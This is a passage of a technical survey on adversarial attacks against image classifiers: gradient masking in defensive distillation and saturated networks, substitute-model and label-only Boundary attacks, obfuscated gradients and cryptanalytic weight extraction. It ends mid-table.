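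Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran the older saliency map attack on them. Its success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new L2 attack, however, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples any farther from the original inputs.

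Carlini and Wagner wrote that they couldn't explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after they divided the logits by T. Rounding therefore doesn't fully explain why that attack failed. But the fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and the stronger attacks found adversarial examples for the same kind of network every time.

White-box access made these repairs easy, but an attacker without it can instead attack a substitute model or use the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues.

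### The revised version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original method had masked the gradients without reducing the model's errors. They still passed information from one network to another, but trained both at T = 1 instead of at a high temperature.

In the new version, the second network's training labels include the first network's uncertainty. To measure it, Papernot and McDaniel ran the first network 20 times on each training image with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons, and recorded how much the logits varied from run to run. They also gave the second network an additional "outlier" class. If u is an image's uncertainty as a fraction of the highest in the training set, the new label gives 1 − 0.9u to the right class and 0.9u to the outlier class. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 and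 0.45. The second network should then learn to label unfamiliar inputs as outliers, which the owner can reject. They also added a term to the training loss to deal with very small perturbations.

On MNIST, the defense lowered accuracy from 98.41 to 97.28 percent and wrongly rejected under 1 percent of clean images. An undefended network misclassified between 90.8 and 96 percent of the adversarial examples from three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. Against the fast gradient method and the saliency map attack, the defended network correctly labeled or flagged as outliers a large share of the adversarial examples whose perturbations had an L2 size below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still evaded the defense at some settings, which Papernot and McDaniel called an "evasion window".

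Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the new network with examples made on other networks, and these did about as well as direct attacks. That was encouraging, because such examples tend to work better than direct attacks when a defense masks its gradients. But all three attacks already existed, and none was designed to get around the outlier class, so the tests left open how the network would do against an attack tailored to it. Papernot and McDaniel described the evaluation as preliminary. No independent test of the revised method seems to have followed, and later writers mostly discuss the original. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on learning agents, still lists defensive distillation among the defenses, with the warning that it isn't enough by itself.

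### Saturation inside the network

Distillation saturates the softmax at the end of the network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, deliberately saturated the layers before it. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the way networks add up many small, nearly linear effects. Nayebi and Ganguli observed that the branches of a biological neuron seem to add only about 10 to 100 inputs roughly linearly before they respond more like switches. They wanted artificial neurons to behave like switches too, so that a small disturbance would shrink away before it reached the output.

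One of their networks used sigmoid units, which turn an input h into σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h). The curve is steep around h = 0 and flat at both ends, where the output is close to 0 or 1. During training, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty proportional to

σ(h)(1 − σ(h)),

summed over all the units. This expression is also the slope of the sigmoid, so they were directly training the network to have small slopes. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, multiplies the slopes of successive layers together, and a product of several tiny numbers is far tinier still. For networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input, the penalty pushed the inputs below zero, where the slope is exactly zero.

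The results on MNIST were better than those of adversarial training. Against the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.25, the sigmoid network was 94.43 percent accurate with the penalty, 81.71 percent with adversarial training and 0 percent with neither. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, reached 98.45 percent with the penalty. Iterative attacks mostly failed as well. Nayebi and Ganguli ran one attack for 30 million steps without getting the saturated network to classify a 3 as a 7, although fewer than ten steps were usually enough against an ordinary network.

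"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" attributed the robustness of distilled networks to their geometry, in which an image could move a long way without much change in the output probabilities. That description also fits a network with masked gradients. Flat probabilities hide the decision boundary from an attacker, but the boundary may still be very close to the image.

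Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own three-layer saturated networks and examined the gradients before attacking. In the sigmoid network, more than 98 percent of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 percent of the images, every entry was zero, so the fast gradient sign method had returned the image unchanged and the evaluation had counted that as a successful defense. The attack succeeded on 62 percent of the remaining images.

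Brendel and Bethge recovered the gradient by lowering the gain of the sigmoids while computing it, which means multiplying each sigmoid's input h by a number below 1. For a unit with h = 50, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻²², but in single precision σ(50) is exactly 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. With a gain of 0.1, the output is 0.993, still close to 1, and the computed slope is about 0.0007 instead of 0. They used the gradient of the softened network to build each adversarial example, then gave the example to the original saturated network. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with distillation.

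| Saturated network | Clean images | Ordinary fast gradient sign attack | Same attack with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The table shows accuracies, and those in the last column are close to an undefended network's. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and acknowledged that their networks might differ from those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They also didn't repeat the 30-million-step attack. They therefore showed that this kind of training can produce robustness that is only a numerical artifact, but left it to Nayebi and Ganguli to show that their own networks were different.

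Saturation can also mislead evaluations that don't involve an attack. CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, samples gradients at random points near an image to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change the label. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that saturated sigmoids can cause those gradients to round to zero. A fragile model then receives a high robustness score, with no indication of the error.

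### The same fault in later evaluations

A defense can have oversized logits even if its designers didn't use distillation or intend to hide anything. Croce and Hein found them in a CIFAR-10 defense from 2019. Almost every entry of the defense's gradient was zero, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

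To avoid having to guess the constant, they designed a loss that cancels it. The difference of logits ratio is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the right class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom alike, and the loss stays the same. Carlini and Wagner's f doesn't have this property, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle defeat it. Croce and Hein built their loss into AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* uses.

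The correction can also scale the logits up instead of down. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defense that weights training images by how close they are to the decision boundary. The stronger attack in that paper multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still lists rounding errors among the main reasons that attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robustness. To reduce these errors, the paper proposes dividing the logits by the current gap between the top two and multiplying by a constant chosen to keep the error small. In the enlarged one-pixel example, the gap at x = 0 is 700. With a constant of 1, which an earlier version of the method used, the rescaled gap is 1, the probability of A is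 0.73, and the loss rises at a rate of 0.38. The attacker gets a usable gradient without knowing that the logits had been multiplied by 100.

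## Recovering usable gradients with substitute models and approximations

Dividing a distilled network's logits by its temperature doesn't help an attacker who sees only labels. Some defenses also alter the image before classifying it, for instance by rounding every pixel. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and dividing the logits doesn't change that. Attackers got around both obstacles without using the target's own gradient. The coin-flip test by Ilyas and his co-authors suggests that a gradient only has to be roughly right, so an attacker can take one from a similar model or from a simplified copy of the defense.

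Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that build a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so there is no slope to follow, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already fooled one with adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it. Papernot and his co-authors argued that the weakness was general, because an attacker can discover the directions in which a model is sensitive by other means even if the defender hides them.

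### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Their means was a substitute model. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one network to fool another that does the same task, even if the two have different designs. The difficulty is that training a substitute normally takes tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot and colleagues started with about a hundred and let the target label the rest:

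1. Collect a few seed images of the right general kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record its label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each image x in the set, add the new ones to the set, and return to step 3.

The rule in step 5 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x),

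with λ usually set to 0.1. They called it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class output with respect to every pixel. The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. When the researchers tried adding random noise to choose the new images, the substitute failed to learn. The rule spends queries in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, where the target's labels have most to add.

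The plus sign in the rule can keep the attacker from getting new points, as the one-pixel picture shows. Suppose the attacker has two seeds, x = 0 labeled A and x = 1 labeled B, and the substitute has already learned that A becomes less likely as x grows. The rule pushes the first seed below 0 and the second above 1. Clipping them to the permitted range puts both back where they started, so the attacker learns nothing about the boundary at 0.7. With a minus sign, the new points are 0.1 and 0.9, and later rounds move closer to the boundary. Papernot and his co-authors found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds gave better substitutes, and suggested clipping as the reason. Against one neural network, the share of test images on which the substitute and target agreed rose from 78.01 to 89.28 percent.

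Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on it and sends the results to the target.

The first target was a network at MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers automatically. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and, 36 hours later, could query a classifier with 94.97 percent accuracy. They couldn't see its design, and it returned only labels. They trained one substitute from 150 digits in the MNIST test set and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes were only 81.20 and 67.00 percent accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples made with the first and 78.72 percent of those made with the second. All the examples were made with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, a large step that can change each pixel by nearly a third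 of the range from black to white. People can still read the digits.

Models on Amazon's and Google's services, each about 92 percent accurate, resisted the attack no better. With a logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94 percent. Amazon also returned probabilities, but the researchers did not use them. At Google's minimum price, 800 queries cost 40 cents. The attack costs far less than stealing a neural network because the substitute's gradient only has to point in a similar direction to the target's, and the researchers found that the two gradients were correlated.

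### Photographs

Digits are an easy case, and there was less evidence on natural images. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a network they had trained on small colour photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They needed 500 or 1,000 seeds instead of 100, and six doublings brought the number of queries to 32,000 or 64,000. Between 64.24 and 69.03 percent of the adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.3. The least accurate substitute, at 60.12 percent accuracy, did as well as the others or better, which again suggests that accuracy matters little. But traffic signs of one kind look nearly as alike as handwritten 7s do, whereas photographs of dogs vary more. The researchers also found that larger inputs and more complex models required more queries, and an Inception image has 87 times as many values as one of their traffic signs. They listed this increase in queries as one way for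 a defender to make the attack harder.

A substitute trained only on labels can also miss adversarial examples that one trained on logits finds. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) assumes the attacker can read the target's logits. The attacker adds random noise of several strengths to each image they want to alter, records the target's logits for each noisy copy, and trains a substitute to reproduce them. Small amounts of noise seldom change the label but do change the logits, so the substitute learns how the target behaves close to each image. The attack broke four defenses that hid their gradients, and it found adversarial examples that the label-only substitute method and a transfer attack both missed. A defender who tests a model only with those two methods can therefore overestimate its robustness.

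### Distilled targets and a telling comparison

Substitutes had the clearest advantage against gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they applied it to a substitute and transferred the results. Labels are enough here because distillation enlarges the logits without moving the boundary much, so training a substitute on a distilled network's labels doesn't cause it to saturate. A single step on the substitute could also produce inputs that the distilled networks misclassified, which Carlini and Wagner hadn't managed in one step by dividing the logits.

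The researchers then tested adversarial training. They trained two digit classifiers on fast-gradient-sign examples, one with a step of 0.15 and one with a step of 0.3, and attacked each directly and through a substitute.

| Step in training | Step in attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
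| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with the full model can do everything an attacker with only labels can, including training a substitute. If a direct attack does clearly worse than a transferred one, it must therefore be following a bad gradient. With the weakly trained network, going through a substitute raised the success rate from 10 to 39 percent and from 43 to 71 percent, so there were errors that the network's own gradient didn't lead to. With the strongly trained network, the substitute made almost no difference at 0.3 and did much worse than the direct attack at 0.4, as one would expect of a model whose gradients are informative. Attacks on the substitutes succeeded at least 93 percent of the time in every row, so the 1.31 percent wasn't caused by failure to fool the substitute.

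Papernot and his co-authors concluded that training against very small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training against larger ones stops the black-box attack. The comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a transferred attack that clearly beats a direct one proves masking, but one that fails may have used a poor substitute. Later results on CIFAR-10 also count against using the size of the training step to judge whether a defense only masks the gradient. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a network on single-step examples with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Its accuracy rose from 71.0 percent on clean images to 77.0 percent under a single-step attack of 8/255, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. Under projected gradient descent with the same limit, its accuracy was 0 percent. A network trained in the same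 way at 8/255 kept 26 percent accuracy against AutoAttack in one run and none in another.

Researchers still compare transferred attacks with white-box attacks to check for gradient masking. According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), the primary sign of obfuscated gradients is that transferred attacks work better than white-box ones. In its tests on an object detector, transferred attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had large effects, and the paper treats this as evidence against masking.

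### Masking that a network learns

OpenAI had already suspected that adversarial training could mask gradients by accident, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how. Training lowers the loss on adversarial examples produced by a single gradient step. A network can achieve this by classifying everything near the original image correctly, or by bending its loss sharply around the image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. Both give a low training loss, and nothing in the procedure favours the first.

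In the one-pixel picture, the second solution would be a small ripple at x = 0 that makes the loss fall at first as x rises. The fast gradient sign method would then push x below 0, and clipping would return it to 0. But the classifier would still be wrong for every x above 0.7.

They examined an Inception-v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained in this way on ImageNet. Its gradients were larger than an ordinary network's, with an average size of 0.17 against 0.10, so this masking had nothing in common with the vanishing gradients of distillation. The gradient was simply a poor guide to what happened a little further away. The remedy was to take a random step first, using half the permitted perturbation, and compute the gradient from there. The error rates for a limit of 16/256 were:

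| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Worst attack transferred from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | similar to 64.8% |

Against the adversarially trained network, the random step followed by one gradient step even beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3 percent. A random first step from the original image was more useful than a first step along the gradient.

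Ensemble adversarial training, in the last column, is a defense against substitute models. It adds adversarial examples made from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient, so the easiest way to lower its loss on them is to classify them correctly. The error rate on transferred attacks fell from 40.8 to 33.4 percent. A larger network's rate fell from 34.5 to 27.0 percent, compared with 20.2 percent on clean images. That network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of the 2017 Kaggle competition, where attackers had no access to the defenses.

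The method offered much less protection against an attacker with the weights, as the bottom row shows. Tramèr and colleagues presented it as a defense against black-box attacks, and their black-box tests covered only attackers who prepare their images on other models and never query the target. They noted that an attacker who could read confidence values might estimate the gradient by finite differences and then use the random step, but that this would not work on a model that returned only labels. Part of the protection therefore depended on hiding the scores. Average accuracy in the competition could also mislead, since the winning defense in the final round averaged 95.3 percent over all the attacks but only 11.8 percent against the worst of them.

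### Replacing the part that has no gradient

By 2018, designers commonly tested their defenses with strong iterative white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, and many new defenses appeared to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the design of the defense rather than by what the network learns. The paper describes three causes of obfuscated gradients and a remedy for each.

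A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense includes a step that can't be differentiated or that causes numerical errors. Suppose the one-pixel classifier first rounds x to the nearest quarter, so that z = 7 − 10·round(x). The logit now changes in jumps, and its slope at x = 0 is exactly zero. An attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, running the real defense to get its output but replacing the problematic step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Rounding changes x very little, so the simplest replacement is to treat it as if it did nothing. The slope is then −10 again, a step of 0.75 gives z = −0.5, and the label changes to B. Rounding has also reduced the change needed to cause a mistake, because every x above 0.625 now rounds to 0.75 or more.

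The attacker has to keep the real step when computing the output and use the replacement only when computing the gradient. With some defenses, using the replacement for both failed completely or worked far less well, presumably because the attack was then optimising against a different classifier. Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps to average out the errors.

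Thermometer encoding, one of the shattered-gradient defenses, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel passes a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp that starts at the same threshold.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that change the image or the network at random for every input. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

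∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random change. So the attacker draws several random changes at each step, computes a gradient for each and averages them, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Against a defense that randomly switched off neurons, averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. The designers of another defense, which resized each image at random and added a random border, had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging brought that defense to zero as well, even when Athalye and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got wrong ten times out of ten.

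Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop, for instance one that repeatedly adjusts an image to make it look more like the training data. Differentiating through the loop multiplies the slopes of all its steps. A hundred steps that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterization, which means searching only among images that the loop would leave alone. If g is the cleaning loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h with

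g(h(u)) = h(u) for every u,

and then varies u instead of the pixels. The loop drops out of the calculation, because f(g(h(u))) is just f(h(u)).

For several of the defenses, Athalye and his co-authors give both the accuracy under the designers' strongest attack and the accuracy under their own:

| Defense | Data | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
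| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the second row, adding the encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about half of the images safe at the same limit. The network's training examples came from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never trained on strong ones. The designers' own results contained a warning, since adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67 percent, well below the 80 percent that their white-box attack left.

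By the paper's count, the attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to show that the generator itself could produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would pass on unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly and altered them enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using the backward-pass approximation, succeeded 45 percent of the time. The other two of the nine defenses used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for them. One kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The other kept 15 percent at half that limit, close to what its designers had reported.

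The nine defenses don't represent everything published, because the selection left out ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security, and two defenses with proofs. But *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that tailored attacks later broke thirteen more defenses in the same way.

The remedies are still standard tools. *DRIFT* (2025) combines the backward-pass approximation with averaging to test defenses that transform images. It reports that accuracy with JPEG compression, one of the oldest of these defenses, drops to 0 percent on all four models tested. Newer defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, are harder to test. Computing exact gradients through such a model takes a lot of time and memory, so attackers often compute gradients as if the cleaning did nothing, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based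 Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes. A diffusion model changes an image much more than rounding does, so if an attack using this approximation fails, the approximation may be at fault.

### Recovering the weights from labels

A substitute only imitates the target, but cryptographers have since shown that an attacker can use the target's labels to recover its weights and compute the true gradient, at least for some small networks.

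The method works on ReLU networks, in which each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches between these two states, so its decision boundary is flat except where a switch makes it bend. An attacker can find a point on the boundary by bisection, then follow the boundary, using labels to stay on it, until it bends. At the bend, the input to some neuron is exactly zero. All the bends caused by a given first-layer neuron lie on one flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the neuron's weights, apart from their scale and sign. More measurements settle the sign, which determines the side of the surface on which the neuron is active. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one.

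Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented this attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, which appeared at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT in 2025. Earlier label-only extraction had managed at most four neurons. They applied their attack to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and recovered the weights and all the signs. They acknowledge that the experiment took shortcuts. When attacking each layer, it assumed that the earlier ones were already known exactly. It also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and used the model's internals to calculate the directions of the boundary. The experiment therefore tested the steps of the attack separately and did not extract the model from labels alone.

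Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned the claim that the work required grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They pointed out that a neuron active for every input never switches, so it never bends the boundary. Its weights still affect the output, and the attack can't continue correctly without them. In trained networks, they found that the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. Their partial solution was to infer the combined effect of such neurons from bends that the next layer causes.

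Sorting the bends was the other bottleneck, because the original method compares them in pairs and each comparison is slow. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead computes an approximate weight vector from each bend and groups the vectors that are nearly parallel. This took about a minute for 2,000 bends, compared with an estimated 847 hours for pairwise comparison. Using labels alone, the attack recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two layers of a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and of 26 neurons in the third. It also recovered the 2,550 weights in the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, using about 2.1 billion queries.

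In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete extraction of trained networks from labels in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, with roughly 14,000 parameters each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of test inputs. These inputs were random noise instead of pictures, but the recovered weights were also within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones. The attacker has to know the network's architecture, send arbitrary real numbers as inputs and rely on high-precision arithmetic. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the need to know the architecture.

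An attacker who sees only labels can't determine the overall scale of the logits, so one who rebuilds a network with a saturated softmax could choose a scale at which the gradient is usable. But this would be a very expensive way to find an adversarial example. The networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries each to rebuild, and those with six took about 106 billion. At 50 cents per thousand queries, that would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million per network, for classifiers far smaller than Inception-v3.

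## Random walks that use only the label

Rebuilding a network from its labels takes billions of queries, but an attacker who wants one image misclassified only needs to find the part of the decision boundary closest to that image. In the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the attacker searches for it by starting with an image that already has a wrong label and moving it toward the original. Nearly all earlier attacks started from the original.

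### Bisection on one pixel

In the one-pixel picture, the attacker starts with two labels, A at x = 0 and B at x = 1, so the boundary must lie between them. A query at 0.5 returns A, which narrows the interval to 0.5 to 1. A query at 0.75 returns B, which narrows it to 0.5 to 0.75. Each further query halves the interval, and after ten queries it runs from about 0.6992 to 0.7002 and is 1/1024 wide. The attacker keeps the upper end, which the model labels B, as an adversarial example only 0.0002 beyond the boundary at 0.7.

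The attack does not need a gradient. In the saturated version of the example, where the logit gap is 700 − 1000x, the computed gradient at x = 0 is exactly zero, but all ten labels stay the same. They also stay the same if the owner rounds the probabilities or stops publishing them. If the classifier rounds the pixel itself to the nearest quarter, the boundary moves to 0.625, and bisection still finds it.

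The same search works on photographs. The attacker blends the original, with weight 1 − α, and any image that the model labels differently, with weight α, then bisects to find a small α at which the label is still wrong. This gives a point on the boundary, but usually one much farther from the original than necessary, because the line toward an arbitrary image is seldom close to the shortest path to the boundary. The rest of a label-only attack is a search for a better direction.

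### How the walk works

The Boundary Attack repeats two small moves:

1. Find a starting image with a wrong label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives every pixel a random value, and draws again if the model happens to return the original's label. In a targeted attack, any image that the model puts in the target class will do.
2. Take a random step sideways, to a nearby image at the same L2 distance from the original.
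3. Take a small step straight toward the original.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the previous one. Then go back to step 2.

To step sideways, the attacker draws random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and scales them together to a fraction δ of the current distance to the original image. The attacker adds them to the current image and moves the result back onto the sphere around the original. The step toward the original then shortens the distance by a fraction ε.

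Two pixels are enough to show why this makes progress. Let the original be black in both pixels, and let

z = 7 − 6x₁ − 8x₂,

with label A as long as z is positive. The nearest mistake is 0.7 away, at x₁ = 0.42 and x₂ = 0.56. Suppose the walk has reached x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, which is on the boundary but 0.92 away from the original. A sideways step of a tenth of that distance can go in two directions. One leads to x₁ = 0.92 and x₂ = 0.11, where the label is A, so the attacker discards it. The other leads to x₁ = 0.88 and x₂ = 0.29, where the label is still B and there is now some room between the image and the boundary. The attacker can use that room to move inward, to a distance of about 0.85. At the nearest point itself, both sideways directions lead back to A, and the walk can get no closer.

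The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways step, δ, and of the inward step, ε, during the walk. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label, since a random step from a point on a flat surface is equally likely to land on either side. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary to curve away within them, and the attacker shortens δ. If half or more do, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker tests the inward step separately and adjusts ε in the same way, based on its success rate. ε has to shrink as the walk nears the original, and the attack has converged when ε reaches zero. Brendel and colleagues found almost nothing else to tune.

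The method is slow because it chooses its sideways steps at random. With two pixels, one of the only two sideways directions helps. But an Inception image has more than 268,000 independent sideways directions, and a random step is nearly at right angles to the most useful one. Each successful step therefore makes very little progress, and the walk needs many steps.

The random walk does reach a good solution. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved toward a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat in the image, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. Ten runs of the attack on another single image ended at two different solutions, both about the same distance from the original, so the starting point had little effect on that distance.

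The attack needs only a yes or no at each step, so the attacker can choose what counts as success. Success could mean that the right class has dropped out of the model's top five, or that a speech recogniser's transcript contains enough wrong words.

### Same labels, same walk

If two models give every possible input the same label, the Boundary Attack finds the same adversarial example for both after the same number of queries, provided that both runs use the same starting image and random numbers. The first query is the same in both runs, and each later query depends only on the random numbers and the labels so far, so all the queries are the same.

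Defenses that change only what the owner publishes alongside the label don't affect attacks that use only labels. These defenses include removing the scores, rounding them, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, which can reduce the computed gradient to zero but never changes which logit is the largest.

Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment had shown that removing the scores does not remove the adversarial examples, but it left open whether an attacker could still find them. Against these defenses, a label-only attack can find the same adversarial examples as it would on the undefended model, with no extra work.

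The argument holds only if the two models agree on every input. Equal accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that, because the walk mostly queries noisy images near the boundary, which no test set contains. The label must also depend only on the input, and the owner must keep answering queries, so models that add randomness and services that watch for suspicious queries have to be analyzed separately. The argument also doesn't show that the attack will find an adversarial example on the undefended model.

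Defensive distillation doesn't meet the first condition, because it produces a new network. Only an experiment can show whether the new network's decision boundary is farther from the images than the original's.

### The test on distilled networks

Brendel and colleagues trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's published code, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same design. They gave the Boundary Attack only the top label. For each network they report the median, over 1,000 images, of the squared L2 distance between the original and the adversarial example, divided by the number of pixel values:

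| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The gradient attack fails on both distilled networks because their saturated softmax leaves no usable gradient. The label-only attack works on all four networks.

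The table gives squared distances, which exaggerate the differences between networks. If we take square roots and measure pixels from 0 to 1, the typical distance rose from about 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST (a factor of 1.08) and from about 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 1.5).

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations for the two kinds of network fairly similar, which is truer of MNIST than of CIFAR-10, where the distilled network needed a perturbation half again as large. That increase is not negligible, and it probably isn't specific to the random walk, because Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which works quite differently, also needed a larger perturbation on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. The boundary of that network therefore seems to lie somewhat farther out. It is less certain that distillation moved it, because any retraining shifts the boundary a little and the experiment compares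 only one network of each kind.

The gain is far too small to count as protection. A distance of 0.20 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.0036, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. The distance grows by only half and the change stays invisible, so most of the steep fall in attack success in the original evaluation of distillation came from the missing gradient, not from the larger distance.

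### Compared with attacks that have the gradient

The Boundary Attack would be a poor test of defended networks if it found only large perturbations on undefended ones. Brendel and colleagues therefore compared it with three gradient attacks on undefended networks. One was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the closest boundary of that linear model, and repeats. The measure is the same as before. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are standard networks for ImageNet photographs.

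| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
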